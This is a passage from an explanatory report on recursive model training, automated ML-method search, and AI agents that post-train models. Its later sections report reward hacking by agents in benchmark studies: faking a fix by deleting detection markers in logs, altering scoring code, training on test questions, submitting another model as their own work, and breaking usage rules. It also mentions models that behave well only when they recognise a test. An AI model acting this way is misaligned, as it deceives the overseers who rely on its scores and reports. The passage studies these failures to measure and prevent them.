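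Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained chains of small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data came from a model. Replacement made each generation worse, while accumulation kept the error steady or lowered it. When the researchers trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. A model can therefore lose something rare while its average error stays small, and the behaviour that matters most for safety may occur only in rare situations.

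Accumulating data also brings no improvement in the regression model. The sum starts at 1 and only rises, so the first model, which was trained only on real data, remains the best in the chain. A later model could surpass it only if training involved more than copying the predecessor's output.

### Filtering by a check

A developer can discard bad outputs before the next round of training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models this, again using linear regression. A verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, which may be wrong, and accepts a generated example only if the label is close enough to what that estimate predicts. Without this filter, each round adds noise but does not move the model in any particular direction on average, whereas filtering moves the model towards the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier speeds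 up this movement but does not change the estimate the model approaches.

A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead a developer. Suppose the true coefficient is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9, and the model's estimate starts at 12. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the verifier's estimate, the model's estimate is 9.98 after five rounds, and its error has fallen from 2 to about 0.02. This improvement is real, but it occurs because the estimate passes 10 on its way to 9. With further rounds, the error rises toward 1.

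Yi and colleagues observed the early gains in practice. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and had a verifier keep the best 10% of its output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real digits. But the verifier had itself learned from those 60,000 digits, so the loop was passing on information from data that had already been collected. With weaker verifiers, the gains levelled off early or reversed. Feng et al. (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that imperfect verifiers could still prevent collapse in a mathematical task and in news summarisation.

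Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, proved that errors grow exponentially in recursive training without enough real data. They also proved that a model can prevent this without an outside verifier by filtering its outputs according to its own confidence, even if all the training data is synthetic.

Their result holds only under certain conditions, and a crude confidence filter can speed up collapse. In the bell-curve example, discarding every sample more than two standard deviations from the mean cuts the variance to 77% of its original value after one round and to about 8% after ten, regardless of the number of samples. A model can also avoid collapse without improving. Filtering by confidence can help remove a model's stray errors, but not the errors it makes confidently.

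### The gap between generating and verifying

People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. If the same is true of a model, it can train on the answers it judges to be good and improve without outside help. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage with the generation-verification gap:

gap = average quality of the outputs after filtering − average quality before filtering.

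The model filters its outputs using its own judgement, but their quality is measured against a true standard, such as the correct answers. If the next model imitates the filtered outputs closely, its gain in quality is at least the difference in quality between the filtered and unfiltered outputs, minus a small error from imperfect imitation.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and its check accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones pass, so 57% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 17 points over the model's original 40%. If the check accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero.

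If the check stayed this good on every question, repeated training would raise the model's accuracy to 100%. In practice, a model systematically misjudges answers to some questions. Suppose the check accepts right answers twice as often as wrong ones on 70 of 100 questions, but accepts wrong answers twice as often as right ones on the other 30. The model starts at 40% accuracy on every question and trains on the answers the check accepts.

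| Round | Correct on the 70 questions | Correct on the 30 questions | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 48% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 55% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 61% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The gains stop at 70% because the model ends up giving a single answer to each question, which leaves the filter nothing to choose between. The limit depends only on the model's judgement at the start. Changing the judge along the way would not help unless something made it more accurate, and nothing inside the loop provides information about which of its judgements are wrong. The model also no longer gives any correct answers to the 30 hard questions. It used to get each of them right on some attempts, and an outside verifier could have picked out those answers.

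Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. When the models trained repeatedly on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every model size. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts.

The gap varied by task. On trivia questions it was below one point, even for a model that answered 41% correctly, presumably because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model solved only 9% but had a gap of 17 points. Smaller models had almost no gap on these puzzles, although checking a sudoku is in principle far easier than solving one. In a separate comparison with a fixed verifier, the gap shrank when a more capable model generated the answers. A fixed verifier may therefore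 become less useful as each model in a chain improves on the last.

A system can keep gaining ability after it stops receiving new information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find that move just by reading the rules. A program that plays against itself can become much stronger because the rules determine who won, regardless of how the program evaluated its position. A proof checker provides the same kind of independent test in mathematics. The lack of new information does limit training when a task requires facts that the training loop cannot compute or judgements that it cannot test independently.

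Without such a test, a model may learn to satisfy its own judgement. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) warns that a model rewarded by its own assessment can learn to give answers that are more consistent but wrong. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) describe loops that stall when the verifier's scores keep rising but accuracy does not. Pu and colleagues cite work in which the scores used to accept updates rose while externally measured correctness fell.

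### The Alignment Game

The models described so far assume that a correct answer exists, but much of what an AI system writes can only be judged by preferences, which differ between people. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a chain in which the owner and the public repeatedly select outputs. The owner decides which outputs the model learns from, and the public's likes and shares determine which ones survive online.

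Each party gives every possible output *x* a fixed score, *r*(*x*). It picks from a small pool of outputs at random but favours high scores, so that in a given pool

chance of picking *x* = e^*r*(*x*) / (sum of e^*r* over the pool).

An output with a score of 1 is chosen over one with a score of 0 in 73% of comparisons. In each round, the owner picks from the existing outputs, and the next model learns to reproduce the distribution of these picks exactly. The public then picks from the new model's outputs, and those picks join the data for the next round. Over time, generated data far outweighs the original data.

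Falahati and colleagues prove that the long-run outcome depends on how far the two parties' favourite outputs overlap.

- If their favourites are the same, the model ends up producing only those, and with a single favourite it produces one output forever.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive, and everything that just one party loves disappears.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's favourites survive, and among these the ones that the public dislikes least.

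The unwanted outputs vanish exponentially fast in all three cases, because small preferences compound. When the pools are large and one output scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of the first to the second grows by about 10.5% in each round of selection. After 100 rounds, the ratio has grown by a factor of about 22,000. So if an evaluator scores flattery slightly higher, a long chain could end in almost nothing but flattery, unless someone changes the scores.

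The third outcome is less well supported than the first two. In the paper's idealised update, only the owner's picks directly affect the next model, and the public influences it only through the stored data. If both parties' selections acted fully on the model in every round and the pools were large, each output's weight would grow with the sum of its two scores, and the outputs with the highest combined score would win, no matter who chose first. A simulation with points on a plane favoured the owner, but a test with GPT-2, an early language model, was ambiguous. The two parties preferred sentences of different lengths, and the output settled at about four words. Falahati and colleagues give the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so the result could be either a compromise or an outcome that favours the owner.

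Their impossibility theorem says that when the parties' favourites differ, this kind of selection cannot have all three of these properties:

1. *Full coverage.* Outputs that only the owner loves and outputs that only the public loves both keep some share forever.
2. *Symmetric influence.* Swapping the two parties' scores would not change the outcome.
3. *Independence from the start.* The outcome does not depend on what the first model produced.

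Falahati and colleagues conclude that designers must choose which property to give up, but their other theorems show that designers have less choice than this. When the favourites differ, at least one party's distinctive favourites always die out, so full coverage fails regardless of the other two properties. The starting point also matters, because the surviving outputs keep the relative shares they had in the first model. Preserving variety would require a different mechanism, such as reserving a share of the data for each party or regularly adding new human writing.

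### An unwanted trait over many generations

The same reasoning applies to a single bad habit that each model may pass to the next. The following is an illustration and not a measurement. Let *m*(*t*) be the percentage of test conversations in which generation *t* shows the trait, for example by telling users that it ran a test when it did not. Then

*m*(*t* + 1) = ρ · *m*(*t*) + ε,

where ρ is the share of the trait that passes to the next generation and ε is the amount that each round of training newly introduces. If ρ is below 1, the trait settles at ε / (1 − ρ), wherever it started. If ρ is 1 or more, it keeps growing.

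| Share passed on (ρ) | New error per generation (ε) | Trait at the start | After ten generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 points | 1% | about 1.7% | settles at 2% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 points | 1% | 3% | keeps growing |
| 1.1 | 0.2 points | 1% | about 5.8% | grows faster and faster |

After one generation, these three chains are at 1.1%, 1.2% and 1.3%. An ordinary evaluation could easily fail to tell them apart, although they develop completely differently in later generations.

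Copying alone would tend to keep ρ near or below 1, but selection can raise it. With Pope's biased filter, for example, the ratio of hostile to favourable texts grew by about 3% a round at the removal rates assumed earlier. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model that both generates and judges its training data may amplify its systematic biases. A good filter lowers ρ. If it catches half of the inherited examples, ρ falls from 1.1 to 0.55, and the trait settles at about 0.4%.

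The formula's most dangerous assumption is that ρ stays constant. A trait such as lenient grading weakens the checks that are supposed to remove it, so ρ may rise as the trait spreads. If ρ starts at 0.9 and increases by 0.01 for every percentage point of the trait, a chain that begins below about 7.2% settles at about 2.8%, while a chain that begins above 7.2% keeps growing. A developer who had seen only the first kind of chain would have no warning of the second. But developers may also notice a trait once it becomes common and correct it, which lowers ρ.

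The formula also assumes that *m* is the true rate. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the measured rate can stay flat while the real one climbs. The formula also treats traits separately, though training against one may strengthen another. Estimating ρ for real models requires experiments that follow a trait through successive generations.

### The error threshold in genetics

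Biology has a similar threshold. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how much genetic information a population can maintain when copying is imperfect. Suppose a successful genome has *L* letters, each letter has a chance *u* of a copying error, and the genome reproduces *s* times as fast as its mutants. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)ᴸ, so if mutations back to the original are negligible, the genome persists only when

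*s* · (1 − *u*)ᴸ > 1.

When *u* is small, *L* must stay below about ln(*s*) / *u*. With a tenfold advantage and one error per 10,000 letters, the longest sustainable genome has about 23,000 letters. Beyond that length, errors accumulate faster than selection removes them, and the successful genome is lost among its mutants. Organisms can carry longer genomes if they proofread their copies, which lowers *u*.

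In a chain of models, as in Eigen's model, errors have to be corrected faster than they arise. Eigen's numbers do not carry over, because a student model does not copy its teacher letter by letter, so *L* and *u* have no obvious meaning for it. Eigen's copying errors are also random, while a training procedure may push every generation in the same direction. Developers have the advantage that they can return to a saved model or to the original data, whereas a virus cannot go back and recopy an ancestor.

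One consequence of the inequality does seem relevant to alignment. If a gene gives no reproductive advantage, *s* is 1, and the left side falls below 1 for any error rate above zero. Selection then does not preserve the gene, however accurate the copying. The same applies to honesty in situations that no test covers. Choosing the best-scoring model in each generation preserves that honesty only if it correlates with something the tests measure.

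## Experiments in automated search for machine-learning methods

People can also use selection by score to find better training methods. For about a decade, researchers have automated this search with one common loop: propose a change to the method, train a model with it, measure the result, and keep or discard the change.

In Andrej Karpathy's open-source project *autoresearch* (2026), an AI agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands on its own, edits the code that trains a small language model. The agent keeps an edit if the trained model's score improves. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries another. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents nearly the same instructions for another set of tasks. Its instructions ask for a few sentences on why the best solution worked, but only in a final report, after the agent has finished choosing which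 changes to keep.

Keeping a change therefore does not require knowing why it works. But this knowledge can improve the proposals, since an agent that has found out why a model fails may suggest a better fix than one that changes settings at random. People can also use their own knowledge to limit what the loop may propose.

### Architectures and optimizers

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2017) used a neural network, the controller, to design image-recognition networks. They trained a network from each design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and used its accuracy as the controller's reward. After 12,800 designs, the search had produced a network with an error rate of 3.65%, about 0.1 percentage points lower than that of a similar human design.

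In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested how much sophisticated search methods contribute. They picked designs at random from the same set that those methods search. To save computation, they let many designs share one set of trained weights instead of training each from scratch. On a standard text benchmark, random search reached a perplexity of 55.5, compared with 55.7 for DARTS, a leading search method. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error of 2.85%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS. Random search probably did well because people had already restricted the search to sensible building blocks, so most of the designs were decent.

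Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) removed most of this human knowledge in *AutoML-Zero*. Their search started from empty programs and built whole learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying a matrix by a vector. It repeatedly took the best of a small random sample of programs, copied it with a random mutation, and deleted the oldest program in the population. Good programs were so rare that random search mostly failed. The evolutionary search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, then added refinements that people had also invented, such as averaging the weights over time. In distinguishing two classes of CIFAR-10 images, the best program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

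The most practical result of this kind is Lion, an optimizer, which is the rule that turns slopes into changes of weights. Xiangning Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found it by mutating AdamW, the optimizer that most developers used. If *g* is the present slope for a weight *w*, and *m* is a running average of past slopes, Lion computes

*c* = 0.9 · *m* + 0.1 · *g*

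new *w* = *w* − η · (sign of *c* + λ · *w*)

new *m* = 0.99 · *m* + 0.01 · *g*

where η is the step size and λ sets the weight decay, a steady pull on every weight towards zero. Lion uses only the sign of *c*, so a weight with a steady slope of 5 and a weight with a steady slope of 0.001 get an equally strong push. It also stores one running average per weight, whereas AdamW stores two. It raised the accuracy of some image-recognition models by up to 2 points and cut the computation for one kind of image pretraining by up to a factor of five. On language models it did about as well as AdamW, or slightly better.

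The search scored programs on small, quick training tasks, and some programs that did well on them did badly on larger tasks. The researchers therefore retested the leading programs on larger and larger tasks. They also simplified the winning program by hand, deleting steps that made little difference. Taking these precautions required knowing how such a search can produce misleading results, but not why Lion works.

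### A learning rule made of weights

Lion's update rule fits in three lines, but *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a search for a rule that is itself a neural network. Programs that learn from reward usually learn to predict quantities that people chose, such as the total future reward. In this experiment, each game-playing program also made predictions that nobody had assigned a meaning to. The rule network set the targets for these predictions and for the program's choice of moves.

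A population of programs used a learning rule to learn to play games. Gradient descent then adjusted the rule's own weights, without anyone proposing individual changes, so that the next programs would learn to earn more reward.

The researchers discovered their first rule on 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, it averaged 13.86 over the middle half of its results, higher than every earlier rule, including the one in MuZero, a strong system from the same laboratory. It also beat MuZero on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in the search, so the improvement was not just a fit to the games used for selection. A second rule, discovered with 103 games and other environments, did even better on several unfamiliar tests.

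### Language models that write the proposals

Mutation and gradient descent make changes without any knowledge of programming. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to make the changes instead. The system shows Gemini models earlier programs with their scores and has them write edits. Automatic tests score the edited programs, and the good ones serve as examples in later rounds.

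One of AlphaEvolve's targets was the code that multiplies matrices when Google trains Gemini. This code splits large matrices into blocks, and its speed depends on the block sizes. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing them that made the code 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code had taken up roughly 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. The work took days, whereas engineers had needed months for comparable tuning.

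A Gemini model had thus helped speed up the training of Gemini models. But the faster code performs the same multiplications, so it does not change what a model learns. Engineers could check the code by comparing outputs and running times.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which judges its rewrites by benchmark scores instead of proofs, changes an agent's behaviour and not just its speed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built it to rewrite its own tools and its instructions to the language model underneath, while the weights of that model stay fixed. Each round runs as follows:

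1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that this agent failed and suggests a new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to its own code.
4. The new version takes a benchmark test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score fell.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a selection of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the share solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had given itself more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and a way to produce several solutions and choose between them. Gains were smaller without the archive or when a fixed agent made all the changes.

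Diagnosis matters in this loop because each proposal responds to a particular failure. But a proposal may be wrong, and how often the system builds on the result depends on its benchmark score, not on the diagnosis. Because the changes are code, a person can find and remove unsafe ones, as with the instruction in the Hyperagents experiment, which is much harder to do when agents change a model's weights.

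### Agents that train models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents can improve a base model, one that has had pretraining but little or no further training, on a given benchmark. The agent has ten hours, internet access and one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. It must find its own data and choose its own method, but it may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Four base models and seven benchmarks give 28 combinations. *PostTrainBench* compares the results with those of the official versions of the same models, which their makers trained to follow instructions.

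In the first published results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the official models. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which official training produced small gains, so a point in competition mathematics counts about three times as much as a point in function calling (writing correct commands for other software). A later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the ICML conference, gives 27.9% for the best agent. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2%, and *TrainExplorer* (2026), which organises several agents around one language model, 39.0%.

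| Benchmark | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | TrainExplorer | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
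| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

Function calling is the only benchmark on which agents beat the official models on average. In Rank and colleagues' most striking example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. That result calls for some caution because the same agent trained on this benchmark's test data in some of its other runs. But GPT-5.6 Sol has since averaged 94.4% across the four base models. The agents only had to optimize for this benchmark, while the official models also had to be good at many other things.

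Part of the agents' improvement comes from bringing out abilities that the base models already had. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, the base models scored 8.5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often failed to answer in the required format. Rank and colleagues raised the average score from 7.5% to 18.1% by showing the base models a few worked examples, without training them. They expected an agent to reach about 30% mainly by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. The latest results exceed that level, and an agent has to do more than fix the format to improve them further.

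### Do the agents learn from their experiments?

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely try another method when theirs keeps failing. Across 1,338 PostTrainBench runs, the agent changed its algorithm, source of data or sequence of training stages in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of successive training attempts (2.1%). In the rest, it adjusted details such as the learning rate. The initial choice of method depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually fine-tuned all the weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained a small set of additional weights.

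Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 an experiment journal, a library of techniques, and an adviser, a second agent that diagnosed its results. Scores improved a lot, but the agent followed all 22 of the adviser's suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions to change strategy. On the programming benchmark, the agent recorded in its journal that fine-tuning had stopped helping and wrote a script for reinforcement learning, but never ran it. In other tests, a person told the agent to switch strategy halfway through a run. The agent carried out the new strategy well and finished up to 17.4 points ahead of a copy that had continued on its own.

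TrainExplorer makes agents more systematic. It starts from a library of more than 300 papers and changes one component of the training process at a time, so that it can tell which change caused a gain. On one base model, this rule raised the average score from 34.2% to 37.8%, so knowing which change helped is useful for the search. This is still far from self-understanding, because the system may learn that a new data filter raised the score without learning what the filter changed in the weights.

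A developer can also train a model to be better at this work. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, collected records of stronger models carrying out training tasks and fine-tuned a smaller model on them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the choice of records mattered a great deal:

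- With records of runs that had improved the target model, it scored 26.1.
- With records free of known bad habits, such as failing to teach the target model where to end an answer, it scored 30.7.
- With records that met both conditions, it scored 53.3.

Selecting methods by their results worked much better when people added what they had learned about the causes of failure. Gao and colleagues did not then have the improved model train its own successor.

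Even good agents waste many attempts. In the same tests, 49% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training iterations and 21% of GPT-5.5's brought an improvement. Agents may also fail to recognise their best result. *MMPostTrainBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on models that handle images, sound and video, and found that the submitted model could be as much as 5.4 points worse than the best one the agent had already evaluated. To reduce the number of costly attempts, *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes research agents trained partly on predicted experimental results.

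### A general model for about $12,000

A PostTrainBench agent produces a specialist model. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead asked agents for a single model that was good at mathematics, logic, programming, general knowledge, following instructions and multi-step tasks. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, started from the base model Qwen3-4B and worked for 104 hours without research advice from people. Their environment, also called Athanor, ran the jobs, removed benchmark questions from the data, and prevented the agents from accessing the scoring program.

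On six benchmarks that the agents could see, the model's average score rose from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the maker's standard instruction-following version. On six others that the agents did not know existed, it rose from 9.2 to 48.2, compared with 47.9, so the gains were not limited to the visible tests. The maker's best reasoning version still scored much higher, at 80.5 and 63.0. Although the agents' model and the standard version had similar averages, the agents' model was better at multi-step tasks and worse at mathematics and logic, scoring 62.5 on the hidden puzzles against the standard version's 77.7.

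The campaign cost about $11,800, of which $1,074 went to the agents' inference and the rest to GPU rental. The score passed 60 after about $2,400 of spending, and the last six points cost about $8,000.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the slowdown largely to a lack of variety. Within an hour, all four agents had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main source, and it supplied 76 to 87% of the public data in their first mixtures. They used only 27 of the 447 datasets available. No agent ran a controlled comparison of that collection with another. Agents twice tried to build a model from different data, but both attempts scored lower and the team soon dropped them. In the last two days, the line of models that led to the winner received no new training data. The agents instead used known techniques, averaging the weights of closely related models and training them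 on their own best answers.

The favoured collection also consisted of reasoning that a stronger model had written, so the agents' model learned from a stronger model indirectly, even though the agents were not allowed to consult one. The experiment shows that agents can turn public data into a useful general model at low cost, but not that a base model can improve that much from its own resources.

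One of the larger gains came from finding out why a model kept repeating itself. Agent 3's first fine-tuned model scored 49.7, and many of its answers hit the length limit. The agent read these answers and found that most of those on logic and programming were repeating the same words. The evaluation usually made the model always pick the most probable next word, which encouraged such loops. Reinforcement learning used answers generated with some randomness, which rarely looped, so it had few loops to penalise. Agent 3 therefore removed the randomness from a quarter of the training answers, and the number of loops on its own small validation set fell from 86 to 18. With that change and a rebuilt set of practice problems, the model's main score rose to 57.3. The other agents copied the fix.

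Agent 3 could predict that the change would help because it understood how the model's answers differed between training and testing. A list of scores would not have shown it the cause, but the agent did not need to know what any weight did.

### When the score is the wrong target

Any of these loops keeps a change that raises the score, even if the change improves nothing. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in which the agent falsely reported running tests. They detected the fault using special markers in the agent's log, and one version got a perfect score by removing them.

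PostTrainBench produced many cases of such reward hacking. In early trials, an agent altered the scoring software. Later, Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect the agents' code and data, and it flagged contaminated data 23 times across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science benchmark and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model as its own work after several failed attempts at training. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, but did so after several more hours of work with poor results. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its limited working memory by then.

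Opus 4.6 had the highest average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents find more ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on the benchmark and had no flags, so capability cannot be the whole explanation. The problem persists in newer models. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 for their experiments because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 gave less consistent results in preliminary runs or trained on test data.

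Explicit rules helped prevent cheating in that setting. When Prasad and colleagues removed PostTrainBench's rules against particular forms of cheating, the agent cheated in four of five runs. One of the resulting models scored 99.4% on the programming benchmark, far above the official models.

BAITBENCH measures how often agents take a shortcut planted in the data. In one task, the agent predicts a number from 50 measurements. The examples come in groups, as if several came from the same device, and each group has a fixed offset that the measurements do not reveal. The public test contains the same groups as the training data, so an agent can get an excellent score by looking up a group's past results instead of learning the general pattern. This shortcut fails on a hidden test with new groups. Another task contains near-copies of the test examples. In a third, the correct answers are coin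 flips, so an honest agent can only report that there is nothing to learn.

Prasad and colleagues counted 57.1% of runs across seven agents as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the task with groups, 72.5% for the one with near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. It was still 54.0% in the half of runs that included a rule against relying on leaks or duplicates, compared with 60.2% in the other half. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

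These figures are not rates of deliberate cheating, because the definition also covers solutions that reached a misleading score through ordinary optimisation. Language models did the judging, though a third judge from another company's model family gave a similar overall rate. However, in runs that both original judges had marked as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time. In about a third of its cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned whether its method was valid and submitted the result anyway.

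Better understanding would not necessarily make the loop safer. An agent that knows its score rose because of a leak can reject the change, but the loop's rule is to keep whatever scores higher, and agents in BAITBENCH usually followed it. The hidden test exposed the false gains without any account of how the agent had produced them. On the two prediction tasks, every solution that the judges had marked as reward hacking scored lower on the hidden test than on the public one.

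### Explanations that came afterwards

Researchers have explained some of the discoveries since the search finished. Lion was in use before anyone had a good theory of it. Lizhang Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, proved that it lowers the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. The limit arises because the sign of *c* can push a weight outwards with a strength of at most 1, while weight decay pulls it back with a strength of λ times its magnitude. Beyond 1/λ the pull is stronger, so with λ = 0.5, for example, any weight larger than 2 in magnitude must shrink. The theory also suggested a family of related optimizers that the blind search had not found.

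Other results remain partly unexplained. Real and colleagues recognised many of the methods AutoML-Zero found by reading its programs and testing the effect of removing lines. But when the task had ten classes of pictures, 24 of 30 searches, and none of 30 comparison searches, produced programs that used the average of their own weights to set the learning rate. The researchers showed that this was not due to chance, but they did not know the reason.

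Oh and colleagues could not read their neural learning rule like code, so they studied its behavior. They found that the predictions without assigned meanings often spiked shortly before a large reward or a change in how certain the program was of its next move. The rule also used later predictions to set the targets for earlier ones, a technique human designers know well. These findings describe only some of what the rule had learned to do and fall far short of a proof like the one for Lion.

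Athanor's agents recorded patterns they had found by trial and error, such as that averaging two equally strong models with different training histories gains two to three points. Such a rule can guide the next experiment even without an explanation of why it works. However, the agents had tested this one in only a few cases and on one small base model.

Even Lion's theorem only limits the size of the weights in the networks that Lion trains, and doesn't show whether those networks will answer honestly. Developers have more choice when a search produces ordinary code. In the program that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, Google used a short formula from AlphaEvolve instead of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The formula performed better, recovering on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it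 would do.

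## Experiments in which models learn from data they generate

The agents in PostTrainBench and Athanor mostly trained models on data that people or stronger models had written. A model can also write its own training data, including attempts at problems, grades for those attempts, and the problems themselves. Every such method still uses some input from outside the model, and the gains depend heavily on what that input is.

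### Games with fixed rules

*LongZero* (2026) traces learning without human data back to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. Given a position, the program's network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses these outputs to guide a search through many possible continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. After the program plays each game against itself, training adjusts the network to favour the moves that the search ranked highest and to predict the actual winner. The improved network then makes later searches stronger. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess and shogi as well as Go.

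The program produces every move and evaluation, while the rules of the game determine which moves are legal and who won. Most questions people ask a language model have no such rules.

### Answer keys and self-awarded grades

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), introduced by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, checks a model's attempts against known answers instead of rules. It is designed for questions that have known answers but no worked solutions. The model writes out its reasoning and is fine-tuned on the attempts that reach the correct answer, much like the programming model that trained on its tested solutions. When an attempt fails, the model is given the correct answer, writes reasoning that leads to it, and trains on that reasoning with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, scored 72.5% with this method and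 60.0% when fine-tuned on the answers alone.

Self-rewarding models grade their own answers instead of checking them against an answer key. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues at Meta had a model write several answers to each request and score them against written criteria. They then trained it to make the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Because the same model writes and grades, each round of training also changes the grader. They started with Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on human examples of good answers and of grading. This version beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and two rounds of training on its own grades raised that to 20.4%. However, a language model decided the winners, and the answers more than doubled in length over those rounds. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement lists a preference for long answers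 among the known biases of such judges, so the gain in quality may be smaller than the win rate suggests.

### Inventing the problems

STaR can only train a model on the questions it is given. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this limit by having one model both write and solve the problems. Each problem consists of a short Python program, an input, and the output the program returns. For example, a program that reverses a list turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1]. The model proposes programs and inputs, and a Python interpreter runs the programs on the inputs to get the outputs. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The interpreter checks its answers by running code.

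If *s* is the share of attempts that solve a problem, the model's reward for proposing it is

1 − *s* when *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 when *s* is exactly 0 or 1.

A problem solved in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, while one solved in every attempt earns nothing. This pushes the model towards problems it can only just solve.

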